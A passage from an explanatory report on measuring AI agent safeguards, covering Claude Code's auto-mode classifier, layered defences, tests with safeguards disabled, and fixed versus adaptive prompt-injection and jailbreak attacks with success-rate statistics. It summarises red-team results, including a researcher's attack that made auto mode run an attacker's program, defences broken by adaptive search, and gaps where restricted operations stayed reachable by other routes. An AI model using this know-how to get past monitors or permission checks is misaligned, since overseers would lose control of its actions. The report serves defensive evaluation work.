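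Ji and colleagues object that these reasons are weaker when the project folder contains files that control a running system. Their examples are configuration management, data pipelines and infrastructure-as-code, where software sets up a company's servers to match descriptions in files. An edit to such a file can take effect without the agent running anything, and in an automated session a person might not review the change in time.

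It is unclear how often this happens outside the benchmark. The test used simulated tools, so removing an entry from a list counted as deleting the artifact. With an ordinary cloud storage service, editing a local list usually would not delete the stored files. The risk is more realistic for a team whose software automatically applies whatever the project files specify. The exemption still existed in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, which *Shall We Approve?* tested in the autumn.

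Users' settings can also reduce coverage. Many programmers give Claude Code standing permission to run any shell command so that they don't have to keep approving requests. Auto mode suspends such broad permissions when it starts, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands most capable of doing damage. Anthropic calls this a best-effort measure and says that any list of risky permissions will be incomplete. Even a perfect decision by the classifier may not be enough. As *Approval Laundering* (2026) points out, the software must also make sure that it runs the same action the classifier approved.

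Coverage gaps also occur in systems other than Claude Code. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that outside testers had found activity that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents did not cover.

### When several safeguards work in layers

The coverage formula assumes that nothing else can stop a dangerous action, but most deployed systems have several layers. Besides its classifier, auto mode has a separate program that scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command results, and adds a warning if the content looks like a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack the agent. An injection succeeds only if it gets past this scan, the agent acts on it, and the classifier allows the resulting action.

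For two layers, the share of attacks that get through is:

share that beats both = (share that beats the first) × (share of those that also beats the second)

The second factor is a conditional rate, since it covers only attacks that got past the first layer. A component test of the second layer usually measures its miss rate on all attacks, and that rate may be quite different.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second layer misses 10% of the attacks that beat the first, so together they miss 1%. If the same attacks beat both layers, the pair still misses 10%. The pair could also miss less than 1% if each layer is especially good at catching the attacks that the other misses.

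Independence can fail even if the two layers have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder for any safeguard to catch. In this invented example, 90% of the attacks are crude and 10% are well disguised. Within each type, the layers fail independently:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Disguised | 10% | 82% | 67% |
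| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each layer misses 10% overall, as before, but together they miss 6.8%. Someone who multiplied the two overall rates would expect 1%.

An attacker who targets the whole system makes this worse. Attempts that beat only one layer fail, so the attacker drops them and builds on those that beat both. In the example, an attacker who learned to use only disguised attacks would succeed 67% of the time, even though neither layer had changed. Multiplying miss rates from a fixed list of attacks is therefore likely to overstate a layered system's strength against a persistent attacker. The extra layer may still be worth having, because an attack that beats both is usually harder to find.

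Anthropic argues that its two layers "compound", and that beating both is significantly harder than beating either one. It has good reason to expect some independence between them, because the classifier never receives the planted text. But the article making this argument gives no miss rate for the scan, and no rate for the classifier on injections the scan missed. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded in a later result, which is encouraging about the system as a whole but doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

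OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, contains tentative evidence of overlapping failures. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks. It ran the tests with and without a policy on when the model should stop and ask the user. The policy reduced bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

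The policy more than halved the earlier model's failures, but it lowered the failure rate of its successor, Astra, only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The same proportional reduction would have brought Astra's rate down to about 1.4%. Astra may already have avoided most of the mistakes that the policy prevents, leaving mainly those that neither the model nor the policy would stop. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the two models may also follow the policy differently, and Astra's small improvement could be partly chance.

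### Results with some safeguards switched off

Outside testers often work with some layers disabled. Their results are easy to misread as failure rates for the product that the public uses.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for several configurations of the same OpenAI model. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, used a benchmark that asks an agent to evade the screening by which DNA manufacturers look for dangerous orders:

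| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| First version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

With the production safeguards on, the system blocked every one of these requests, including during the period when GPT-6.2 Astra itself rarely refused. Someone who saw only the 2.1% might conclude that the model had almost no protection against them. The model also didn't necessarily give dangerous help in the other 97.9% of cases. In some of them it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and carried on, although SecureBio warns that the resulting advice might still transfer to harmful sequences.

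The end-to-end result alone would have been misleading too. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests even without classifiers, so the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost a layer of protection. No test of the full system on this benchmark could have revealed the loss, because the refusal rate stayed at 100%. SecureBio found it by testing the model without its classifiers and reported it to OpenAI on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later, before the public release on 17 November. The loss mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and developers may switch them off for trusted customers.

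A single document can also report tests of different configurations. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards, and notes that they measure only one layer of protection. The card also includes a prompt injection test of a version with at least some safeguards enabled, run by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The estimated success rate of Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, with up to 15 attempts at each scenario, was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

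Other tests with the safeguards off measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. UK AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards active, as they are in the public product.

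The 12 out of 12 result therefore measures capability. The chance that someone successfully uses the public model for such an attack is the chance of getting past the safeguards multiplied by the chance that the model then succeeds. UK AISI measured the second factor. A high value makes the safeguards more important but doesn't show how often they fail.

In its account of an earlier incident, AISI said it turns off developers' cyber classifiers to find the most a model can do, and called such choices common practice. Turning off selected safeguard layers can also help testers find weak ones. OpenAI let UK AISI do this with its biological safeguards so that testers could examine the parts separately.

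### Testing whole agents

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the security settings of six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, by comparing results with each setting on and off. They planted misleading or malicious material in 23 coding tasks that the agent could still complete properly. After each run, a program checked the final state of the environment to determine whether the task was complete and whether the attack had taken effect. An attack therefore counted as successful whatever steps the agent had taken.

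| Setting | Attack success, setting off | Attack success, setting on | Effect on task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | Increased |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | Fell by 24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | Fell by 34.0 points |

Automatic approval here means a setting that skips some or all requests for confirmation, so the 95.6% is not a miss rate for auto mode's classifier. The rates with each setting off range from 8.3% to 57.1%, so it is unsafe to rank the settings by how far the rates fell. All six products ran on the same model, GLM-5.2, instead of the models their customers normally use. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a setting, but the attack success rates may be quite different for the products as sold.

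Some of the failures that Zhu and colleagues found resemble the file edits in AmPermBench. A restriction on one tool or command sometimes left the forbidden operation available by another route. The restriction could still get a perfect score in a component test, because it blocked everything it applied to. Zhu and colleagues also surveyed 40 coding agents and found that users have to turn on about half of the security mechanisms that the researchers could confirm. Anyone testing the whole system therefore has to specify which settings were on, because a default installation may have several fewer layers of protection than a carefully configured one.

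Ji and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with auto mode on and with all permission checks bypassed. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without checks and 32.8% with auto mode. The difference is four tasks out of 128, with one run per task, so it could easily be chance. Safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of the 32 service-restart tasks, where auto mode blocked some unauthorised restarts, and fell from 7 to 6 among the artifact tasks. This measure excludes tasks where auto mode prevented damage but the agent then failed to finish, so it probably understates how much auto mode helped.

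End-to-end tests have their own weakness, which *Ajar* examines. An attack can fail because the defence blocked it, or because the agent ignored the planted instruction and never proposed the harmful action. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the agent's behaviour more than the defence's effectiveness. In Yang and colleagues' tests, for example, agents given clear rules proposed no out-of-scope actions, so those runs could not show that the checkers would still have missed some.

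Ajar asks the defence about actions that the agent never proposed. One of its examples comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. The user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which requires changing one standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool. Ajar presents each change to the defence at several points in the task, along with other actions that the task doesn't need.

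It then calculates two scores. The first is the share of unnecessary actions that the defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do. An unneeded look at some data has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment to a stranger has a weight of 27. The second is the share of necessary actions that the defence allows. A defence that blocked everything would get a perfect first score but fail the second.

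The researchers applied this to 97 AgentDojo tasks and five defences, including auto mode. Two defences scored almost the same on unnecessary actions, but their completion rates for ordinary tasks differed by 37 percentage points. The scores also changed when a different model made the decisions and when the researchers asked the same questions again.

These scores are not estimates of how often harm would occur, because agents and attackers might never propose many of the actions tested. They are more useful for judging what would happen if the agent changed. A developer who replaces a cautious agent model with one that is easier to mislead will need the defence to stop attacks that the old agent ignored, and the old system's attack success rate is a poor guide to whether it would.

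## Fixed attack sets versus attackers who adapt

Most tests of a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection use attacks written beforehand. AgentDojo, for example, comes with ready-made templates for planting a harmful instruction in each task. A fixed attack set is easy to run and tests every defence against the same attacks. But a defence can block nearly all the attacks in the set and still fail against most attacks designed to beat it.

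### How a near-zero score can mislead

Any list of attacks covers only a small fraction of the practically unlimited ways to word an instruction. The list also isn't a random sample, because it usually contains attacks that worked on older models, and the developer may have used the same or similar attacks to build the defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that many defences are trained on specific examples and rely on the model to generalise from them. Real attackers also learn from their failures. An attack revised against a particular safeguard is called an adaptive attack.

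A fixed test measures the average success rate of the attacks on its list, while an adaptive test uses the best attack the attacker can find for each goal. If one wording in a hundred works for each goal, a tester who runs every wording will report a 1% success rate, but an attacker who uses feedback to find the wording that works will achieve every goal.

Research on image classifiers had already shown that defences which withstand a fixed set of attacks can fail against attackers who adapt. In the early 2010s, researchers found they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways a person would barely notice. Researchers then published many defences, which others regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In a 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Training classifiers on a fixed collection of altered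 pictures also failed. Training them on new attacks generated during training made them robust, but only against the kinds of attack used. According to Nasr and colleagues, tests of language model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago, because researchers reuse old prompts or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. Language models are also harder to test well, because skilled people still often outperform algorithms at attacking them, while algorithms that need little computing power break image classifiers more reliably than people can.

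### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on twelve defences, which they sorted into four families. Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on example attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, which are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON run an extra check whose details the attacker is assumed not to know.

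The researchers distinguished three levels of access: having the model's internal parameters, sending it inputs and seeing numerical scores, and seeing only its final output. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed. The automated methods all proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. One of them, a search program, could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. When it attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

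Participants in their public competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission but did not know whether a defence was in place.

Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, where the researchers measured both a fixed attack template and their own search. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model:

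| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% (2% as first published) | 96% | 73% |

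The other four defences had their own benchmarks. The adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model perform a different task from the one it was given. The model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but with it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Keeping MELON's design secret gave it limited protection. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with a full one.

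Adaptation does not explain the whole gap between these results and the near-zero rates in the original papers. Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues mention a rate as low as 1% for prompting defences, which matches their result for Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. The choice of underlying model can therefore make a defence look effective against a fixed attack.

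GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no defence, so its success rate was also 0% with every defence added. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 75% with PromptGuard, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Only the adaptive test showed that PIGuard and Spotlighting helped and PromptGuard did not. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to raise the two lower rates as well.

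They warn against using their results to rank the defences, because they evaluated each defence as its original paper did, and those papers used different benchmarks. They also deliberately assumed large computing resources. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how hard it was.

Nasr and colleagues' twelve defences did not include designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail against such a design, although it also limits which tasks the agent can do. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that evolved its strategies over hundreds of rounds tried to extract secrets from several models. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a simple program that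 checked each response before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That program had a narrower job than most safeguards, because it only had to keep particular secrets from getting out.

Nasr and colleagues compared the search program with the people in the competition on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

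### Separating adaptation from repetition

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a fixed list of attacks allows and can learn from each one. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured these two advantages separately, using a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference.

They wrote 21 scenarios in which one model attacks another. In one, the defending model must draft replies to support tickets without revealing a certain code. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can use everything it learned in earlier rounds, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. A program checks whether the defender broke the rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

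When the researchers counted only the first round, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of contests against Opus, 0.0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the contests ended. Both sets come from the same recorded contests, so the models, tasks and scoring rule were identical. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

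To test whether learning mattered, Jain and colleagues reran three of the scenarios with and without the attacker's memory of earlier rounds. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with memory and none of 36 without it, though it had the same 15 attempts in both cases.

In a separate test, memory also helped the defender. The attacker won 57% of contests when each attempt began a new session and 31% when the defender could see the earlier attempts. A product that lets people start over after each refusal is therefore easier to attack than one that keeps track of earlier attempts, although a determined attacker could presumably open a new account.

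These contests involved no real tools. The attacking models' occasional refusals to attack and the 15-round limit probably kept the rates well below those that Nasr and colleagues reported. The results are most useful for showing that a test that stops after the first round can find almost nothing, even when the same attacker would have succeeded a few rounds later.

### Developers and governments find the same gap

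Some developers and some outsiders use both fixed and adaptive attacks. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the study of twelve defences, and both governments and developers have found a large gap between the results when they ran the two kinds of test themselves.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early government example from January 2025. CAISI staff attacked agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with UK AISI to develop attacks for this particular model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

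The result is more convincing because the team developed the attacks on one random subset of tasks and measured them on tasks it had set aside. The attacks worked on those tasks and also transferred to three other simulated workplaces. Separately, CAISI found that trying each attack 25 times instead of once, without revising it, raised the average success rate on a set of five harmful goals from 57% to 80%.

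Google found a similar pattern in its own product. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how defences for Gemini 2.0 performed against three automated attack methods, first without adapting the attacks to the defence and then with adaptation. These are the success rates for two of the defences:

| Defence | Attack method | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
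| Spotlighting | Actor Critic | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Spotlighting | Beam Search | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| Spotlighting | TAP | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | Actor Critic | 46.2% | 59.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | Beam Search | 34.4% | 66.6% |
| Examples in the prompt | TAP | 67.6% | 98.4% |

The same company tested the same defences on the same model, and adaptation still raised the success rate by 7 to 64 percentage points. It made the least difference for TAP against Spotlighting, because that attack already succeeded three times out of four without it. A tester who used only non-adaptive Beam Search would have reported a 13% success rate against Spotlighting and might have considered it a fairly good defence.

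Anthropic's work with Apollo Research on auto mode falls somewhere between the two kinds of test. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo had shared, Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. But Apollo did not study the new version and revise its attacks again, so the results don't show how well that version withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

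### "Adaptive" covers attackers of very different strength

A paper that reports an adaptive attack may have used a weak one. Adaptive attack success rates against PIGuard, for example, vary widely. Fixed attacks almost never succeed against it, whichever model it protects. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive attack raised the success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues reached 49% on GPT-5 Mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports rates of up to 50.0% for a group of defences that includes PIGuard, on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. The models and cases differ, so we can't attribute the whole spread to the attackers.

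An adaptive attack can also fail because its search never gets started. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a training-based defence, tested an existing adaptive attack program. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never had even a partial success, so it had no information about which attempts were better. The paper says this failure was "not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Another team could easily have reported the same result as proof that the defence withstood an adaptive attack.

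Outsiders cannot easily check for this. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that few earlier adaptive attacks come with a reproducible implementation. An existing public attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own attack broke 6 of the 80 with only 25 queries to the defending model. Their strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of attacks within 150 queries against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, and in 34% at the largest budget.

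Fixed attacks can also give the wrong ranking. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The researchers began with an existing injection for each task and allowed up to 64 attempts in total:

| Model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
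| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 FL | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 have almost identical rates on the original injections, but their rates differ by up to 30 points after adaptation. Sonnet 5's rate is about four times GPT-5.5's on the original injections and less than half of GPT-5.5's after adaptation. A customer who chose a model from the first column would probably not choose Sonnet 5, even though it was the most resistant to attackers who adapted.

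The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. On Sonnet 5, 40.57% of attacks succeeded when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, compared with 7.90% when the agent had to change something in an application. The overall rate therefore depends on how many goals of each kind the benchmark contains, just as a miss rate depends on the mix of actions.

### Do worst cases overstate everyday risk?

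Few people who use an AI agent will face an attacker who has a cluster of computers, can make hundreds of attempts and can see the filter's confidence score. A developer could reasonably object that a 95% attack success rate under those conditions is a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary customer.

Good evidence supports this objection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and only 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most human submissions in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues failed too. In the MELON challenge, for example, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be useful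 against unsophisticated attacks.

But the rate per attempt is also a poor measure of the danger. Attackers don't usually care how many drafts fail, because they lose little when a draft fails and can test drafts privately on their own copy of the product. Once an injection works, the attacker can put it on a web page that thousands of agents read. In the replay tests by Jain and colleagues, attacks that had succeeded once worked again on the same model in 67% of trials. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, people found at least one successful attack on every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some of these attacks worked across many models and tasks.

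Neither number forecasts how many users will be harmed, because that also depends on how many people are attacking, what they want, and how often agents read pages the attackers control. The worst-case rate is the right test of a claim that a defence stops attackers, which most of the twelve papers made. It is also the better guide for someone deciding whether an agent that reads untrusted email should be able to make payments, since one successful attack could be very costly. For a low-stakes tool that criminals have little reason to target, the rate on common, known attacks may be closer to what users experience.

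### Two tests of auto mode in August 2026

The Trajectory Labs evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, used attacks that had been optimised, but against a different model. Trajectory Labs developed them on Claude Opus 4.7 and then ran them against the newer Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic published the results on 7 August, along with results for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex:

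| | Permission checks off | Automatic checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Zero successes in 720 runs can't rule out a low success rate. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even with the permission checks off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. If each of the three models made 720 runs, the 0.09% success rate without those checks amounts to about two successes in 2,160.

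These attacks were new to the tested models, but nobody revised them after they failed. Attacks usually become much less effective when moved to another model. In the replay tests by Jain and colleagues, the success rate fell from 67% on the original model to 12% on others. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the success rate on Opus 4.7, so readers can't tell how strong the attacks were to begin with.

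The comparison with Codex has the same weakness. Because the attacks were developed on a Claude model, they may have worked better against the newer Claude models than against GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Codex's result look better than it should. Or Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7, which would favour Claude. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, gives a similar warning about an attack program trained against Claude models. CAISI found that attacks developed on more resistant models tend to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse, and the Codex results fit that pattern.

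Anthropic adds that Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, so the test did not cover the protections in either company's browser extension. It also says that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic check. The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) praised auto mode as better than constant requests for approval, but asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result.

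Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the same claim. Writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), he described an attack designed for Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but in a successful run the attacker's program ran on the user's computer. Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each. Two versions worked in three of five runs and the other in four of five, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

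Five runs are too few for a precise rate, as Rehberger acknowledged when he called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He also tested an attack he had already found to work, so the rate excludes any attacks he abandoned along the way. Neither the 60–80% nor the 0% shows what share of all possible attacks on auto mode would succeed. Trajectory Labs measured how a set of attacks written for an older model performed on newer ones, while Rehberger showed that a skilled person could find at least one attack that usually works on the current product.

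The two tests may also have covered different kinds of attack. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Rehberger's method isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows instructions planted by the attacker. If that's right, a perfect score on 72 prompt-injection scenarios would not show whether the safeguard stops this method. The distinction helps test designers but doesn't matter to a user whose computer is running an attacker's program. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

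Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase of the reply, auto mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and does not guarantee security. The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic. The private reply is consistent with Anthropic's announcement, in which the company warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. But the announcement also featured the zero result prominently, and a reader could easily have taken that result as a stronger promise than Anthropic was willing to make to Rehberger. Rehberger advises running such agents in an isolated environment and monitoring them.

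In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, for example by adding a prompt before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Crosley found nothing in the release notes about whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

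## Success criteria, repeated attempts and small samples

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. With one answer per request, the attack success rate was 0%. With 100 answers per request, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three automatic judges scored the answers. The model, its settings and the requests stayed the same. Two testers who use the same attack on the same system can therefore report very different rates if they collect different numbers of answers or use different judges.

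### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose an attack on some goal succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1% with one attempt, 9.6% with 10, 63% with 100 and 98% with 392. Two testers using the same attack would report success rates of 1% and 98% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 392.

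The formula holds for a single goal. Applying it to an average over many goals usually gives the wrong answer, because some goals are harder than others. In each row of this invented example, the average success rate for one attempt is 1%:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 2% for half the goals, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
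| 100% for one goal in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Real results tend to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong prompt injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Some targets were evidently much harder than others and remained unbroken after 100 attempts.

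The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to the success rate over many attempts. VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a system operated through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

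An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they want one particular goal or would accept any of several. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the differences between goals with a probability distribution, and distinguishes attackers who keep trying one goal from those who pick a goal at random each time. Only the second kind has the average chance of success on every attempt. In the middle row of the table, someone who persists with one randomly chosen goal has a 50% chance of achieving it within 392 attempts, while someone who picks a new goal each time has a 98% chance of achieving at least one in the same number of attempts.

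*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, to measure how reliable an attack is. The usual rule requires only one success. For an attack that works half the time, ten attempts would give a rate of 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under this stricter rule. The usual rule is the better choice for an attacker who needs one success and loses nothing by failing, but the stricter rule might suit one who has only one chance and wants to know whether the attack is reliable.

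### Counting actions or sessions

Action monitors raise the same problem, even when nobody is attacking. After auto mode blocks an action, the agent can try something else. Anthropic says the system hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent that insisted on a dangerous action would get up to three tries. If the 17% miss rate from March applied to each try independently, the chance that at least one of three got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%.

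That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route, and a classifier that has just blocked a command will often block a similar one. But Yang and colleagues found that the classifier's decisions varied when the same actions were replayed, so a per-action miss rate can understate the chance of a miss over a whole session.

The chance of a false block in a session grows in the same way. At 0.4% per action, a session with 100 harmless actions that reach the classifier has about a 33% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that one of its customers, the payroll company Gusto, found a block, right or wrong, in about 10% of its sessions. The difference between this 10% and the 0.4% doesn't by itself mean that auto mode became much stricter, because the first number counts sessions and the second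 counts actions.

### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known 2023 paper on jailbreaks. The paper introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that changes the settings controlling how a model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B, the paper reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, an established rival, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

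For each harmful request, the new method collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG spent 500 steps refining an attack for each request, but the researchers then took only one answer. The new method's 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded, while GCG's 31% is the share for which a single answer did. By the formula, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

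This means the two rates can't settle whether GCG was the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would take one answer for each of 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produced as it ran.

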